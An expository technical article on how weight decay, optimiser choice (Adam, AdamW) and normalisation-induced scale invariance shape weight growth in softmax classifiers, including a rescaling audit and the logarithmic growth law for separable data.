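# Weight Decay, Scale Invariance and Unbounded Weight Growth in Softmax Networks

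## Softmax classifiers, weight decay and training as a dynamical system

A softmax classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into classes by giving each class a probability. Image recognisers are one example. Language models are another, since they treat every entry in their vocabulary as a class and predict which comes next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (mostly weights, the numbers that multiply signals inside the network) in many small steps that lower a measure of error. Weight decay also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step. It is traditionally used to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits noise in the training data, as models with large weights tend to do. Weight decay also affects the path the weights take during training. Without it, the weights of a softmax classifier can keep growing for as long as training runs, even long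 after the predicted classes have stopped changing.

### Logits, softmax and the loss

For each input the network computes one raw score per class. These scores z₁, z₂ and so on are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the terms sum to 1. In the simplest version, described in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. A deep network's final layer computes logits the same way, but from the features produced by earlier layers.

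Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example above, the loss is 0.41. The loss is zero only if p is exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce because the exponentials of the other logits are always positive. The full training loss L(θ) is the average of this loss over the training examples, where θ denotes all the parameters.

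The weight norm ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the weight vector (3, 4) has norm 5. The same definition applies to a single layer or a single row of a matrix.

### Gradient descent and the two forms of weight decay

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Gradient descent steps the other way:

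θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

Here t counts steps and η is the learning rate, a small positive number. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

One way to add weight decay is to change the loss. The L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to it, and the gradient of that term is λθ, so the step becomes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + λθₜ) = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

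The other way, called decoupled weight decay, leaves the loss unchanged and multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step. For plain gradient descent the two forms give the same update, as the line above shows. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) state this in the first proposition of *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the two forms differ for SGD with momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients.

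It fails more seriously for Adam, a very widely used optimiser. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of the gradient and v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by about ηm/√v. The division evens out step sizes between weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. If the L2 penalty sits inside the gradient, its contribution λθ goes through the same division. A lecture by Grosse (2022), *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay*, makes the difference visible by writing the division as multiplication by a matrix C⁻¹:

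- L2 penalty: θₜ₊₁ = (I − ηλC⁻¹)θₜ − ηC⁻¹∇L(θₜ)
- decoupled decay: θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₜ − ηC⁻¹∇L(θₜ)

Loshchilov and Hutter's second proposition is that no L2 coefficient turns one line into the other unless C is a multiple of the identity matrix I.

Under Adam, decoupled weight decay and an L2 penalty can shrink the same weight by different amounts. Suppose η = 0.001, λ = 0.01 and two weights have size 1, one with typical gradients of 10 and the other with typical gradients of 0.1. Decoupled decay shrinks both by 0.00001 per step. The L2 penalty shrinks the first by about 0.000001 per step and the second by about 0.0001, so the weight with larger gradients decays less.

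When the loss does not depend on a weight, the weight's only gradient comes from the penalty. Adam rescales that gradient to a standard size, so, as *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out, the weight moves by about η per step whatever its size. With η = 0.001, a weight of 0.01 loses most of its size in ten steps, whereas decoupled decay would remove 0.01% of it.

Adam with decoupled weight decay is called AdamW. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image-classification experiments, it reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty and made the best decay setting depend less on the learning rate. Many frameworks now use it as the default optimiser, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

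The same weight decay setting can mean different things depending on the optimizer and convention. In the software library PyTorch, the argument "weight_decay" sets an L2 penalty in *Adam*, unless the user sets a separate flag, and decoupled decay in *AdamW*, where the default is 0.01. PyTorch multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, but Loshchilov and Hutter's formula does not, so their λ corresponds to the product ηλ here. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also warns that the decay rate differs by a factor of 2 between two common conventions, for instance when someone writes the penalty as λ‖θ‖² instead of (λ/2)‖θ‖². From here on, λ is the coefficient for which the weights shrink by the fraction ηλ per step.

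### Training as a map

Gradient descent applies one rule over and over. Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, write the rule as a map

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

which takes the parameters at one step to the parameters at the next. Training is then a dynamical system in discrete time, and the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on is its trajectory.

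Real training fits this picture imperfectly. Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that random batches make the map random and a learning-rate schedule makes it change over time. Under Adam, the next weights also depend on the running averages m and v, so strictly the state of the system is the weights plus both averages, or three numbers per parameter.

A fixed point is a parameter setting θ⋆ that the map sends to itself, φ(θ⋆) = θ⋆. For plain gradient descent, the gradient is zero at a fixed point. With weight decay, ∇L(θ⋆) = −λθ⋆, so the gradient step cancels the shrinkage. AdamW has a different balance point because its shrinkage must cancel Adam's rescaled step.

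Close to a fixed point θ⋆, a smooth map is approximately linear, so one training step turns a small deviation d = θ − θ⋆ into roughly Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of φ at θ⋆. For plain gradient descent, J = I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each eigenvalue μ of J belongs to a particular direction. One step multiplies a deviation along that direction by μ, and n steps multiply it by μⁿ, so the deviation shrinks if |μ| < 1 and grows if |μ| > 1. If every eigenvalue has |μ| < 1, the fixed point is linearly stable, and training that starts close enough will converge to it.

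A single weight with loss (h/2)θ² is enough to see this. Its fixed point is 0, its curvature is h, and its one eigenvalue is 1 − ηh. With η = 0.1 and a start at θ = 1:

- h = 1, μ = 0.9: 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, and 0.005 after 50 steps
- h = 21, μ = −1.1: 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.331, and 117 after 50 steps

The loss has a minimum in both cases, but in the second its curvature is so high that each step overshoots the minimum and ends at a higher loss. This happens when the curvature h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. For a network, the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of H, takes the place of h in this comparison.

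An eigenvalue of exactly 1 leaves a deviation unchanged, and networks have many such eigenvalues. Chemnitz and colleagues consider a network with D parameters and q outputs that fits N training examples perfectly. If D exceeds qN, at least D − qN eigenvalues equal 1, because the perfect solutions form a continuous surface and a step along it does not change the loss. A network with a million parameters, ten outputs and 50,000 examples has at least half a million such eigenvalues. Their argument concerns losses that can reach zero, such as squared error, and cross-entropy cannot. But softmax also has a neutral direction, because adding the same constant to all logits does not change its output.

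Deviations in these directions would persist without weight decay, but with it they fade slowly. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay changes J to (1 − ηλ)I − ηH, so an eigenvalue of 1 becomes 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, the eigenvalue is 0.99999, and a deviation shrinks by a factor of 2.7 in about 100,000 steps, which is the relaxation time.

### When there is no fixed point

The linear picture depends on a fixed point θ⋆, which a softmax classifier may not have. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) gives an example in which it still exists. The model has K classes, and its target probabilities are 1 − α + α/K for one class and α/K for each of the others, so α measures how uncertain the targets are. At the fixed point, the softmax output equals the targets. With ten classes, this requires the leading logit to exceed the others by about 4.5 when α = 0.1 and by about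 9.2 when α = 0.001. As α goes to zero, this gap goes to infinity. The eigenvalues of the training map, which are 1 minus terms proportional to α, all rise to 1, so training converges to the fixed point more and more slowly.

Ordinary class labels are the case α = 0. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that the model can classify every training example correctly. Once it does, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 leaves the top class unchanged and lowers the loss, and the model can enlarge the logits by growing its weights. Cross-entropy then has no minimum at finite weights and the optimiser never settles, as Dabbura (2026) puts it in *Why Cross-Entropy Loss Can Never Reach Zero*. (If some examples stay misclassified, enlarging the logits raises the loss on those, and a minimum at finite weights can exist.) Weights that grow for ever have no fixed point around which to linearise.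 One can still fit a linear map to part of the trajectory, and the fit may look excellent, but the map's eigenvalues don't describe convergence to a fixed point.

Unbounded weight growth can also make weights harder to forecast. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes methods, including WNN and NiNo, that predict near-future weights from past ones so that training can skip some optimiser steps. Slow growth probably does little harm over such short horizons. Hoover, James and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in longer forecasts in *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)*. They repeatedly retrained a small classifier on data that drifted periodically, then tried to predict its weights for the next 100 rounds without retraining. For three-class softmax networks without decay, over 99% of the output-layer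 weights drifted in nearly straight lines, and networks with the forecast weights did no better than chance. A decay coefficient of 0.001 restored their accuracy to 1.000. The networks have only 27 parameters and the data are synthetic, so the result shows that the problem can occur, but not how often. The decay was an L2 penalty under Adam, so the coefficient does not carry over to AdamW.

In *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023) use eigenvalues to compare whole training runs. They recorded networks' weights during training, estimated eigenvalues through the Koopman operator (a linear rule that advances functions of a system's state by one step), and treated two runs as dynamically equivalent if their eigenvalues matched. On handwritten digits, the method clearly distinguished networks with 5 hidden units from networks with 40. It relies on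 a theorem about pairs of systems that each converge to a stable fixed point. A run whose weights grow without limit does not converge to such a point, so the theorem does not justify using its eigenvalues to decide whether it is equivalent to another run.

Weights have had the most time to grow late in training, which is also when researchers look for grokking, a jump in test accuracy long after the model has fitted its training data. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracked a gap between two singular values, computed from the sequence of weight updates, through 36 small training runs. In all 12 runs that grokked, each with a decay coefficient of 1.0, the gap fell by a factor of 15 to 110. In 12 runs on the same four tasks without decay, it barely changed. These two groups differ in both decay and learning outcome, so part of the difference in the gap could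 come from decay's effect on the size of the weights and their updates. Results on two other tasks are evidence that decay isn't the whole explanation. The models did not grok these tasks even with a coefficient of 1.0, and the gap fell in only one of those six runs.

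## Finding which weights can be rescaled without changing predictions

The effect of increasing a weight depends on where it sits in the network. Doubling the weights of a classifier's last layer makes its probabilities more extreme but doesn't change its predicted classes. Doubling the weights just before a normalisation layer, which brings signals to a standard size, doesn't change the output at all. People use "scale invariance" for both facts, and sometimes also for the fact that softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Weight growth in the last layer can lower the loss, but growth that leaves the output unchanged cannot. Determining whether a training trajectory can settle therefore requires finding out which weights affect the output when rescaled.

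### Shifting the logits and rescaling them

Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so in an output layer z = Wx + b, adding the same number to all the weights from one input feature leaves the predictions unchanged. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena et al., 2021) shows that each feature's gradient entries sum to zero across the classes, and that the loss has no curvature in the direction of this shift. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of a feature's weights across the classes, while weight decay shrinks that sum by the fraction ηλ per step. Adam divides each gradient entry by a different number, so it can change the sum, though that change does not affect the probabilities.

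Multiplying all logits by a number above 1 also keeps the top class, but it widens the differences between logits and so changes the probabilities. Here are the logits (2, 1, 0) from the previous section, doubled and then multiplied by ten:

| Logits | Probability of first class | Loss if first class is correct | Loss if second class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.665 | 0.408 | 1.408 |
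| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867 | 0.143 | 2.143 |
| (20, 10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

The prediction is the first class in every row. If it is right, scaling up the logits brings the loss close to zero, and if it is wrong, the loss rises in proportion to the scale.

When we multiply all logits by κ, the derivative of the loss with respect to κ at κ = 1 is Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_y, the average logit under the model's own probabilities minus the logit of the correct class y. For logits (2, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the derivative is 1.575 − 2 = −0.425, so making the logits 1% larger lowers the loss by about 0.004. The average cannot exceed the largest logit, so the derivative is negative whenever the correct class has a larger logit than every other class.

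### Networks in which all weights scale together

In a deep network, several layers can contribute to the scale of the logits. Take a network of L layers without biases (constants added to a layer's output) whose activation function is ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive c multiplies its output by c. If every layer's weights grow by the factor c, each layer adds one more factor, and the logits grow by c to the power L:

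z(cθ) = cᴸ z(θ)

A function with this property is homogeneous of degree L. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network turns the logits (2, 1, 0) into (16, 8, 0). The top class stays the same for every input, but the loss changes as shown in the table above. Increasing the weights in all three layers by 1% increases the logits by about 3%.

Biases break the rule because multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the second layer's weighted input by c² but its bias only by c. Suppose a two-layer network computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x) + b and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. With w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −2 and x = 1.5, the result is −0.5. Doubling all three parameters gives 4 × 1.5 − 4 = 2, so the prediction changes from "no" to "yes".

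Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break the rule because the added copy has no weight to scale. Two such layers in sequence, each with a single weight w, together compute (1 + w)²x. For w = 1, doubling the weights multiplies the output by 2.25, compared with 4 for a homogeneous network of degree 2. The factor rises to 3.6 for w = 10 and 3.96 for w = 100. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as near-homogeneous if any departure from the exact rule grows with a lower power of the weight norm than the leading term does. Biases, residual connections and smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU satisfy this definition, and the image recogniser ResNet-50 without its normalisation layers is near-homogeneous of degree 50.

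The homogeneous formula describes such a network more accurately as the weights grow, so it is least reliable early in training, when the weights are small. The definition does not cover normalisation layers or the softmax inside attention layers.

### Weights that a normalisation layer follows

RMSNorm, a common normalisation layer, divides a vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries. If RMSNorm normalises the vector Wx, multiplying the weight matrix W by any c > 0 multiplies both the vector and its root mean square by c. The two factors cancel, so the loss satisfies L(cW) = L(W).

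The other properties of scale-invariant weights follow from differentiating that equation, which *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* (2022) does in a short proof. Here w is the weights written as a single vector.

- Differentiate L(cw) = L(w) with respect to c and set c = 1. The right side does not depend on c, so ⟨∇L(w), w⟩ = 0, where ⟨ , ⟩ is the sum of products of matching entries. The gradient is perpendicular to the weights.
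- Differentiate with respect to w. The chain rule gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so ∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c. Doubling the weights halves the gradient.
- Differentiate with respect to w once more. Now c²H(cw) = H(w), so H(cw) = H(w)/c². Doubling the weights divides the Hessian by four.

For example, the two-weight loss L = w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the direction of (w₁, w₂). At (1, 1), the gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), which is perpendicular to (1, 1), and the second derivative in w₁ is 0.5. Doubling both weights to (2, 2) leaves the loss unchanged, halves the gradient to (−0.25, 0.25) and quarters the second derivative to 0.125.

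These rules change the fixed-point analysis of the previous section. With weight decay, a fixed point of gradient descent needs ∇L(w) = −λw, so the gradient must be parallel to the weights. A perpendicular gradient can satisfy this only if w is zero, so scale-invariant weights have no nonzero fixed point under plain gradient descent with weight decay. Their norm can still level off while their direction keeps changing, as a later section describes. Without decay, each step is perpendicular to the weights and so lengthens them slightly, even though the extra length does not reduce the loss.

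By the Hessian rule, shrinking the weights can make training unstable. With η = 0.1, steps overshoot once the curvature passes 2/η = 20. If the curvature is 8 at a weight norm of 10, halving the norm without changing the weights' direction raises it to 32, which is past this limit. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) proves that when only one block of parameters is scale-invariant, shrinking it raises the curvature within that block and leaves the curvature among the other parameters unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian is at least as large as that of any diagonal block, so shrinking one block can raise the sharpness of the entire network.

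Exact invariance depends on details of the layer. Batch normalisation standardises each neuron separately over a batch of examples, so each neuron's incoming weights can be rescaled on their own. RMSNorm divides a whole layer's output by one number, so the weight matrix has to be rescaled as a whole, along with any bias added before RMSNorm. After training, batch normalisation uses stored statistics instead of the batch's own, so doubling the weights doubles its output apart from an offset.

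Most implementations also add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid division by zero, and ε does not scale with the weights. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (Kim, Kawano et al., 2026) gives a formula for the resulting error. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and signals of root mean square 1, doubling the weights changes the root mean square of the output by about four parts in a million. With signals of root mean square 0.01, doubling the weights raises it from 0.954 to 0.988. A nominally invariant layer can therefore be noticeably sensitive to scale when its signals are weak.

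### Trading scale between adjacent layers

Scaling some weights alone changes the output, but rescaling a neighbouring layer can compensate. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor α and dividing its outgoing weights by α leaves the output unchanged. Differentiating this invariance, as Kunin and colleagues do, shows that ⟨gradient, weights⟩ is the same for the neuron's incoming side (with its bias) and its outgoing side.

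When two matrices multiply each other directly, they can be changed in more ways than rescaling. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that any invertible matrix and its inverse can be inserted between them without changing the product. This applies to attention, where a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) compares positions in a text by multiplying vectors from a query matrix with vectors from a key matrix.

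*A Mesoscopic View of Transformer Weights Through Row and Column Scale Fields* (2026) tests such rescaling on a trained transformer. Using reciprocal changes to even out the scales of paired channels changed the loss by only about 10⁻⁷, the rounding limit of the arithmetic. Flattening the channels' combined scales, with the norm of each matrix held fixed, raised the loss by 0.14 nats per token for the query and key matrices. (A nat is the unit of a loss that uses natural logarithms.) The test covers one trained model, but the reciprocal changes cancel algebraically for any weight values.

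One layer's norm can thus fall during training while the next layer's rises, without changing the function the network computes. The L2 penalty from weight decay is smaller, however, when the norms are balanced. Norms of 4 and 1 have the same product as norms of 2 and 2, but their squares sum to 17 rather than 8.

### The rescaling audit

One can often work out from the architecture which weights fall under which rule, but a direct test is quick and catches mistakes.

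1. Choose a fixed batch of examples and switch off dropout and other randomness. If the network has batch normalisation, let it use the statistics of the batch. Record the logits, the top classes and the loss.
2. Multiply one group of parameters by 2, starting with each matrix together with its bias. Record the same three things, then restore the group.
3. Subtract each example's average logit from all its logits, before and after doubling, and compare. This removes shifts that softmax ignores.

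The factor 2 is convenient because computers store numbers in binary, so doubling introduces no rounding error.

| Logits after subtracting the average | Top class | Loss | What the group is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Same | Same | Scale-invariant, or able only to shift the logits |
| All multiplied by one factor | Same | Changes | Weights that rescale the logits |
| Changed in some other way | Can change | Changes | Neither |

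Checking the raw logits resolves the ambiguity in the first row. If they changed, doubling the group shifted all of an input's logits by the same amount. In the second row, a factor of 2 means degree one, a factor of 4 means degree two, and so on.

The audit uses a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and three classes. The first layer copies the inputs and adds biases of 0 and 1. The output layer copies the two hidden values into the first two logits and sets the third to 0. The input (2, 0) gives hidden values (2, 1) and logits (2, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The right-hand column shows the same test with RMSNorm between the first layer and the ReLU.

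| Doubled group | Logits and loss without normalisation | Logits and loss with RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0), 0.408 | (1.26, 0.63, 0), 0.595 |
| First-layer weights and biases | (4, 2, 0), 0.143 | (1.26, 0.63, 0), 0.595 |
| First-layer weights only | (4, 1, 0), 0.066 | (1.37, 0.34, 0), 0.477 |
| Output weights | (4, 2, 0), 0.143 | (2.53, 1.26, 0), 0.309 |

Without normalisation, scaling either layer's weights rescales the logits, provided the biases are scaled with their weights. With RMSNorm, the first layer becomes scale-invariant, and only the output layer can make the network more confident by growing. The same holds at any depth if RMSNorm follows every hidden matrix, because the logits still have degree one in the weights. Graldi, Orvieto and Koloskova (2026), in *How Multi-Timescale Memory Cools Optimization*, train a digit classifier of this kind, with two hidden matrices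 and an unnormalised output layer. They set ε to zero in the normalisation layers and the optimiser to keep the invariance exact.

### A transformer block and its output layer

Transformers contain many normalisation layers, which makes it tempting to treat all their matrices as scale-invariant. In the common "pre-norm" design, however, each normalisation layer sits before the matrices and a residual connection comes after them. In the notation of *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026), slightly simplified, one block and the output layer compute

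H′ = H + Attn(Norm(H))
H″ = H′ + MLP(Norm(H′))
z = Norm(H″)W_out

where H holds one vector per token, Attn is the attention layer and MLP is a small feedforward network. Suppose a token's vector in H is (1, 0) and attention adds (0, 1). The sum (1, 1) points at 45 degrees. Doubling the attention layer's output matrix gives (1, 2), which points at 63 degrees, and no later normalisation can undo a change of direction.

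Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, list the places where scale matters in such networks. Together with the equations above, their list leads one to expect these audit results:

| Doubled group | Effect | What the group is |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix W_out | Doubles every logit | Rescales the logits |
| Learned gain in the final normalisation | Doubles every logit | Rescales the logits |
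| Query or key matrix | Doubles the attention scores, which sharpens attention | Neither |
| Query or key matrix with query-key normalisation | None, apart from ε | Scale-invariant |
| Value matrix or attention output matrix | Doubles what attention adds to H | Neither |
| A feedforward matrix | Changes what the feedforward network adds to H′ | Neither |
| Token embeddings | Doubles the starting value of H, but not what the blocks add | Neither |

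Query-key normalisation puts a normalisation layer directly after the query and key matrices. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) notes that the usual version keeps a learned gain, which can still change the sharpness of attention even though the scale of the matrices no longer affects it.

A group of matrices can be scale-invariant even if no single matrix in it is, so testing one matrix at a time can miss an invariance. One such group consists of the token embeddings and, in every block, the matrices that produce the final output of the attention layer and of the feedforward network. Doubling them all doubles every term added to H, so H doubles everywhere and the normalisation layers remove the factor. Many models use one shared matrix for the embeddings and W_out, and in those models doubling the group also doubles the logits. It is therefore worth auditing joint groups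 too, at least the group of all matrices that add to H.

A version of the audit that takes less compute needs only one backward pass. The inner product ⟨∇L(W), W⟩ is the rate at which the loss changes as W is scaled up, so it is zero for scale-invariant weights. Kim and colleagues predicted which kinds of matrix should give zero in each of eight transformer designs, then computed the inner product on fixed validation batches for models with 124 million parameters. All 54 predictions held, as did all 34 in a repeat on models with a billion parameters. The plain pre-norm design and one modelled on Meta's LLaMA had no scale-invariant matrices. Adding query-key normalisation made only the query and key matrices invariant, whereas every matrix they tested was invariant in nGPT, a design that normalises the weights themselves.

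During training of a LLaMA-style model with 124 million parameters, Graldi and colleagues measured the slope of the loss with respect to the scale of each of 60 matrices. After the early warm-up phase, the loss responded only weakly to rescaling any of them. In a related check, changes of at most 0.07% in the norms of individual matrices moved the loss by at most 0.00025 nats per token. These results support treating the matrices as approximately invariant over small changes in norm, but provide little evidence about what happens when a norm doubles. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026), which assumes exact invariance for such matrices, describes the assumption as a strong idealisation.

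A zero slope can also mislead, because the slope is zero wherever the logits already have the best scale for the data. In the model with uncertain targets in *Muon in Associative Memory Learning*, with ten classes and α = 0.1, the loss at the fixed point is 0.500 and its gradient is zero. The weights would therefore pass the inner product test for scale invariance, but doubling them raises the loss to 0.813. It is safest to use the inner product for a first pass over many matrices, then double any group that appears invariant and check both the logits and the loss.

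## Estimating how fast the softmax loss makes weights grow

Weights that rescale the logits keep growing only if growth keeps lowering the training loss, and whether it does depends on the data. For a linear classifier, whose logits are weighted sums of the input features, theory gives an exact condition for continued growth and the rate of that growth. The theory is less complete for deep networks.

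### When the loss has a finite minimum

Move the weights of a linear classifier along a straight line. For every training example, the gap between the correct logit and each other logit changes in proportion to the distance moved, so a direction of movement falls into one of three cases:

- **Some gap shrinks.** A wrong class eventually overtakes the right one on that example, and the loss rises towards infinity.
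- **No gap changes.** The loss is flat. Adding the same number to all the weights of one feature does this.
- **No gap shrinks and at least one grows.** The loss falls for as long as the weights move and never reaches a lowest value.

If the data allow no direction of the last kind, the loss has a finite minimum, unique up to movement along flat directions. If the data are separable, any weights that classify every example correctly give such a direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the gradient then cannot be zero at any finite weights. Moving along a separating direction reduces the loss on every example, so the slope of the total loss in that direction is a sum of negative terms.

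Data can also be partly separable. Suppose one feature marks examples that belong to class A 70% of the time and to class B otherwise, and a second feature marks examples that always belong to class A. The weight on the first feature settles at log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 (log is the natural logarithm throughout), while the weight on the second grows without bound. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, prove that every two-class data set splits this way. Gradient descent converges to a finite optimum in one set of directions, and in any remaining directions the weights grow like log t, where t is the number of steps.

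### One weight

The simplest separable problem has two classes, one weight w and one example whose correct logit exceeds the other by w. The loss is log(1 + exp(−w)), and gradient descent takes the step

w ← w + η/(1 + exp(w))

From w = 0 with η = 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.88 and 1.17. Each step is smaller than the last, but none is zero. To find the long-run rate, treat the steps as continuous, so that dw/dt = η/(1 + exp(w)). Multiplying out and integrating from w = 0 gives

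w + exp(w) = ηt + 1

For large t the exponential dominates the left side, so w ≈ log(ηt). With η = 1 the weight is about 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. The loss is about exp(−w), or 1/(ηt).

Logarithmic growth has no limit, but it is slow enough to overlook. Between steps 1,000,000 and 1,010,000, the weight increases by only 0.01. Making the learning rate ten times as large increases the weight reached by any given late step by only 2.3. If the learning rate changes during training, the sum of the learning rates so far replaces ηt, so a schedule that decays to zero can stop the growth even though the loss has no minimum.

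The size of the input matters more. If the input is γ instead of 1, the same calculation gives w ≈ log(ηγ²t)/γ. With γ = 0.1 and η = 1, the weight reaches 92 after a million steps. Examples that are hard to tell apart therefore produce larger weights.

### The log t theorem

Soudry and colleagues extend this result to any number of weights and examples. For two classes, an example's margin is the amount by which its correct logit exceeds the other. Dividing the margin by the weight norm gives the normalized margin, which depends only on the direction of the weights. The maximum-margin direction makes the smallest normalized margin in the training set as large as possible. That largest value, γ, corresponds to the input size in the one-weight example.

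Their theorem needs separable data, full-batch gradient descent and a constant learning rate small enough for the loss to fall steadily. The loss function must be smooth, decrease towards zero and have an exponential tail, as the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−margin)) does. From any starting point, the weights then follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and has length 1/γ. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all data sets, and in the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t. The norm therefore grows like log(t)/γ, which means that each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3/γ. The loss falls like 1/t, and for almost all data sets the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction at a rate of order 1/log t.

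The proof starts from the fact that no finite weights have zero gradient. Gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, so the norm of the weights must go to infinity. Each example's contribution to the gradient is then roughly exp(−margin). Suppose the smallest margin grows like log t and another example's margin grows like 1.5 log t. Their contributions are 1/t and 1/t^1.5, so after 10,000 steps the first is 100 times the second, and the second's total contribution over all steps is finite. The examples with the smallest margins, called support vectors, therefore determine the direction of the weights. A weight vector that is a positive combination of its own support vectors satisfies the optimality conditions for the maximum margin. Logarithmic growth is also self-consistent, since log t increases by about 1/t per step and the support vectors' gradient also has size 1/t.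 The rest of the proof shows that the errors in these approximations have a finite sum.

The direction converges slowly because ρ(t) doesn't shrink. If ρ(t) displaces the weights sideways by 1, they point 8 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction when their length is 6.9 and 4 degrees away when it is 13.8. Reaching the smaller angle takes a thousand times as many steps.

The theorem applies to large t and does not give its constants. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, gives bounds that hold from the start of training for the exponential loss exp(−margin), in the limit of very small steps. With inputs of length at most 1, a starting loss of 1 and a starting norm near zero, the norm at time t (the learning rate times the number of steps) lies between log(1 + γ²t) and log(1 + γ²t)/γ². For γ = 0.5 and t = 1,000,000,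 the bounds are 12.4 and 49.7. The one-weight formula gives 24.9, which is within the bounds but about a factor of two from each.

Bao's simulations also show the direction moving most of the way to the maximum-margin direction while the norm is still growing slowly, so a direction that looks nearly settled is no evidence that the norm has settled. The accompanying guarantee typically covers alignment only up to a cosine of about √γ, which is an angle of 60 degrees for γ = 0.25.

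Practical learning rates are often too large for the loss to fall at every step. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that the growth law still holds for any constant learning rate. The loss may oscillate at first, but it is eventually at most a constant divided by t. The weights' component along the maximum-margin direction is at least log(t)/γ + log(ηγ²/2)/γ, and their other components stay bounded. The proof assumes that the support vectors span the data.

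In an example with two data points of the same class, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), the first weight always increases because both points push it up. The two points push the second weight in opposite directions, so it can overshoot zero, but never by more than the step size η. Once the first weight is large, both gradients shrink like 1/t and the overshooting stops. This depends on the logistic loss having a bounded gradient. With the exponential loss on the same data, the second weight changes sign at every step and the loss goes to infinity if η ≥ 4, γ < 1/4 and the starting point is suitable.

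### Several classes and several layers

For softmax with K classes, Soudry and colleagues prove that each class's weight vector follows the same formula, wₖ(t) = ŵₖ log t + ρₖ(t), under the same conditions of almost all separable data sets and small enough steps. The vectors ŵₖ have the smallest total squared norm that keeps each example's correct logit at least 1 above its other logits. The smallest gap between a correct logit and the largest wrong one therefore grows like log t, and the probability the model assigns to wrong classes shrinks like 1/t.

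In a deep network that is homogeneous of degree L, the logits scale with the weight norm to the power L, so a logit gap of about log t requires a norm of only about (log t)^(1/L). Lyu and Li (2019) prove this rate in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. Between a thousand steps and a million, the norm grows by a factor of about 1.26 in a three-layer network and doubles in a linear classifier. The loss falls slightly faster than 1/t, by a factor of (log t)^(2−2/L).

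Their result applies once the training loss summed over all examples drops below log 2, for logistic loss or cross-entropy. Each example's loss is then also below log 2, so every example is classified correctly. Most software reports the average loss, for which the threshold is log 2 divided by the number of examples, or about 0.000014 for 50,000 examples. For ReLU networks, the proof covers only the limit of infinitely small steps. It shows that limiting directions of the weights satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but saddle points can satisfy these too, so the proof leaves open which direction the weights take.

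Cai and colleagues prove a similar result for near-homogeneous networks under exponential loss. If training has reached a strong form of separation, the weights then converge in direction and the normalised margin increases almost steadily.

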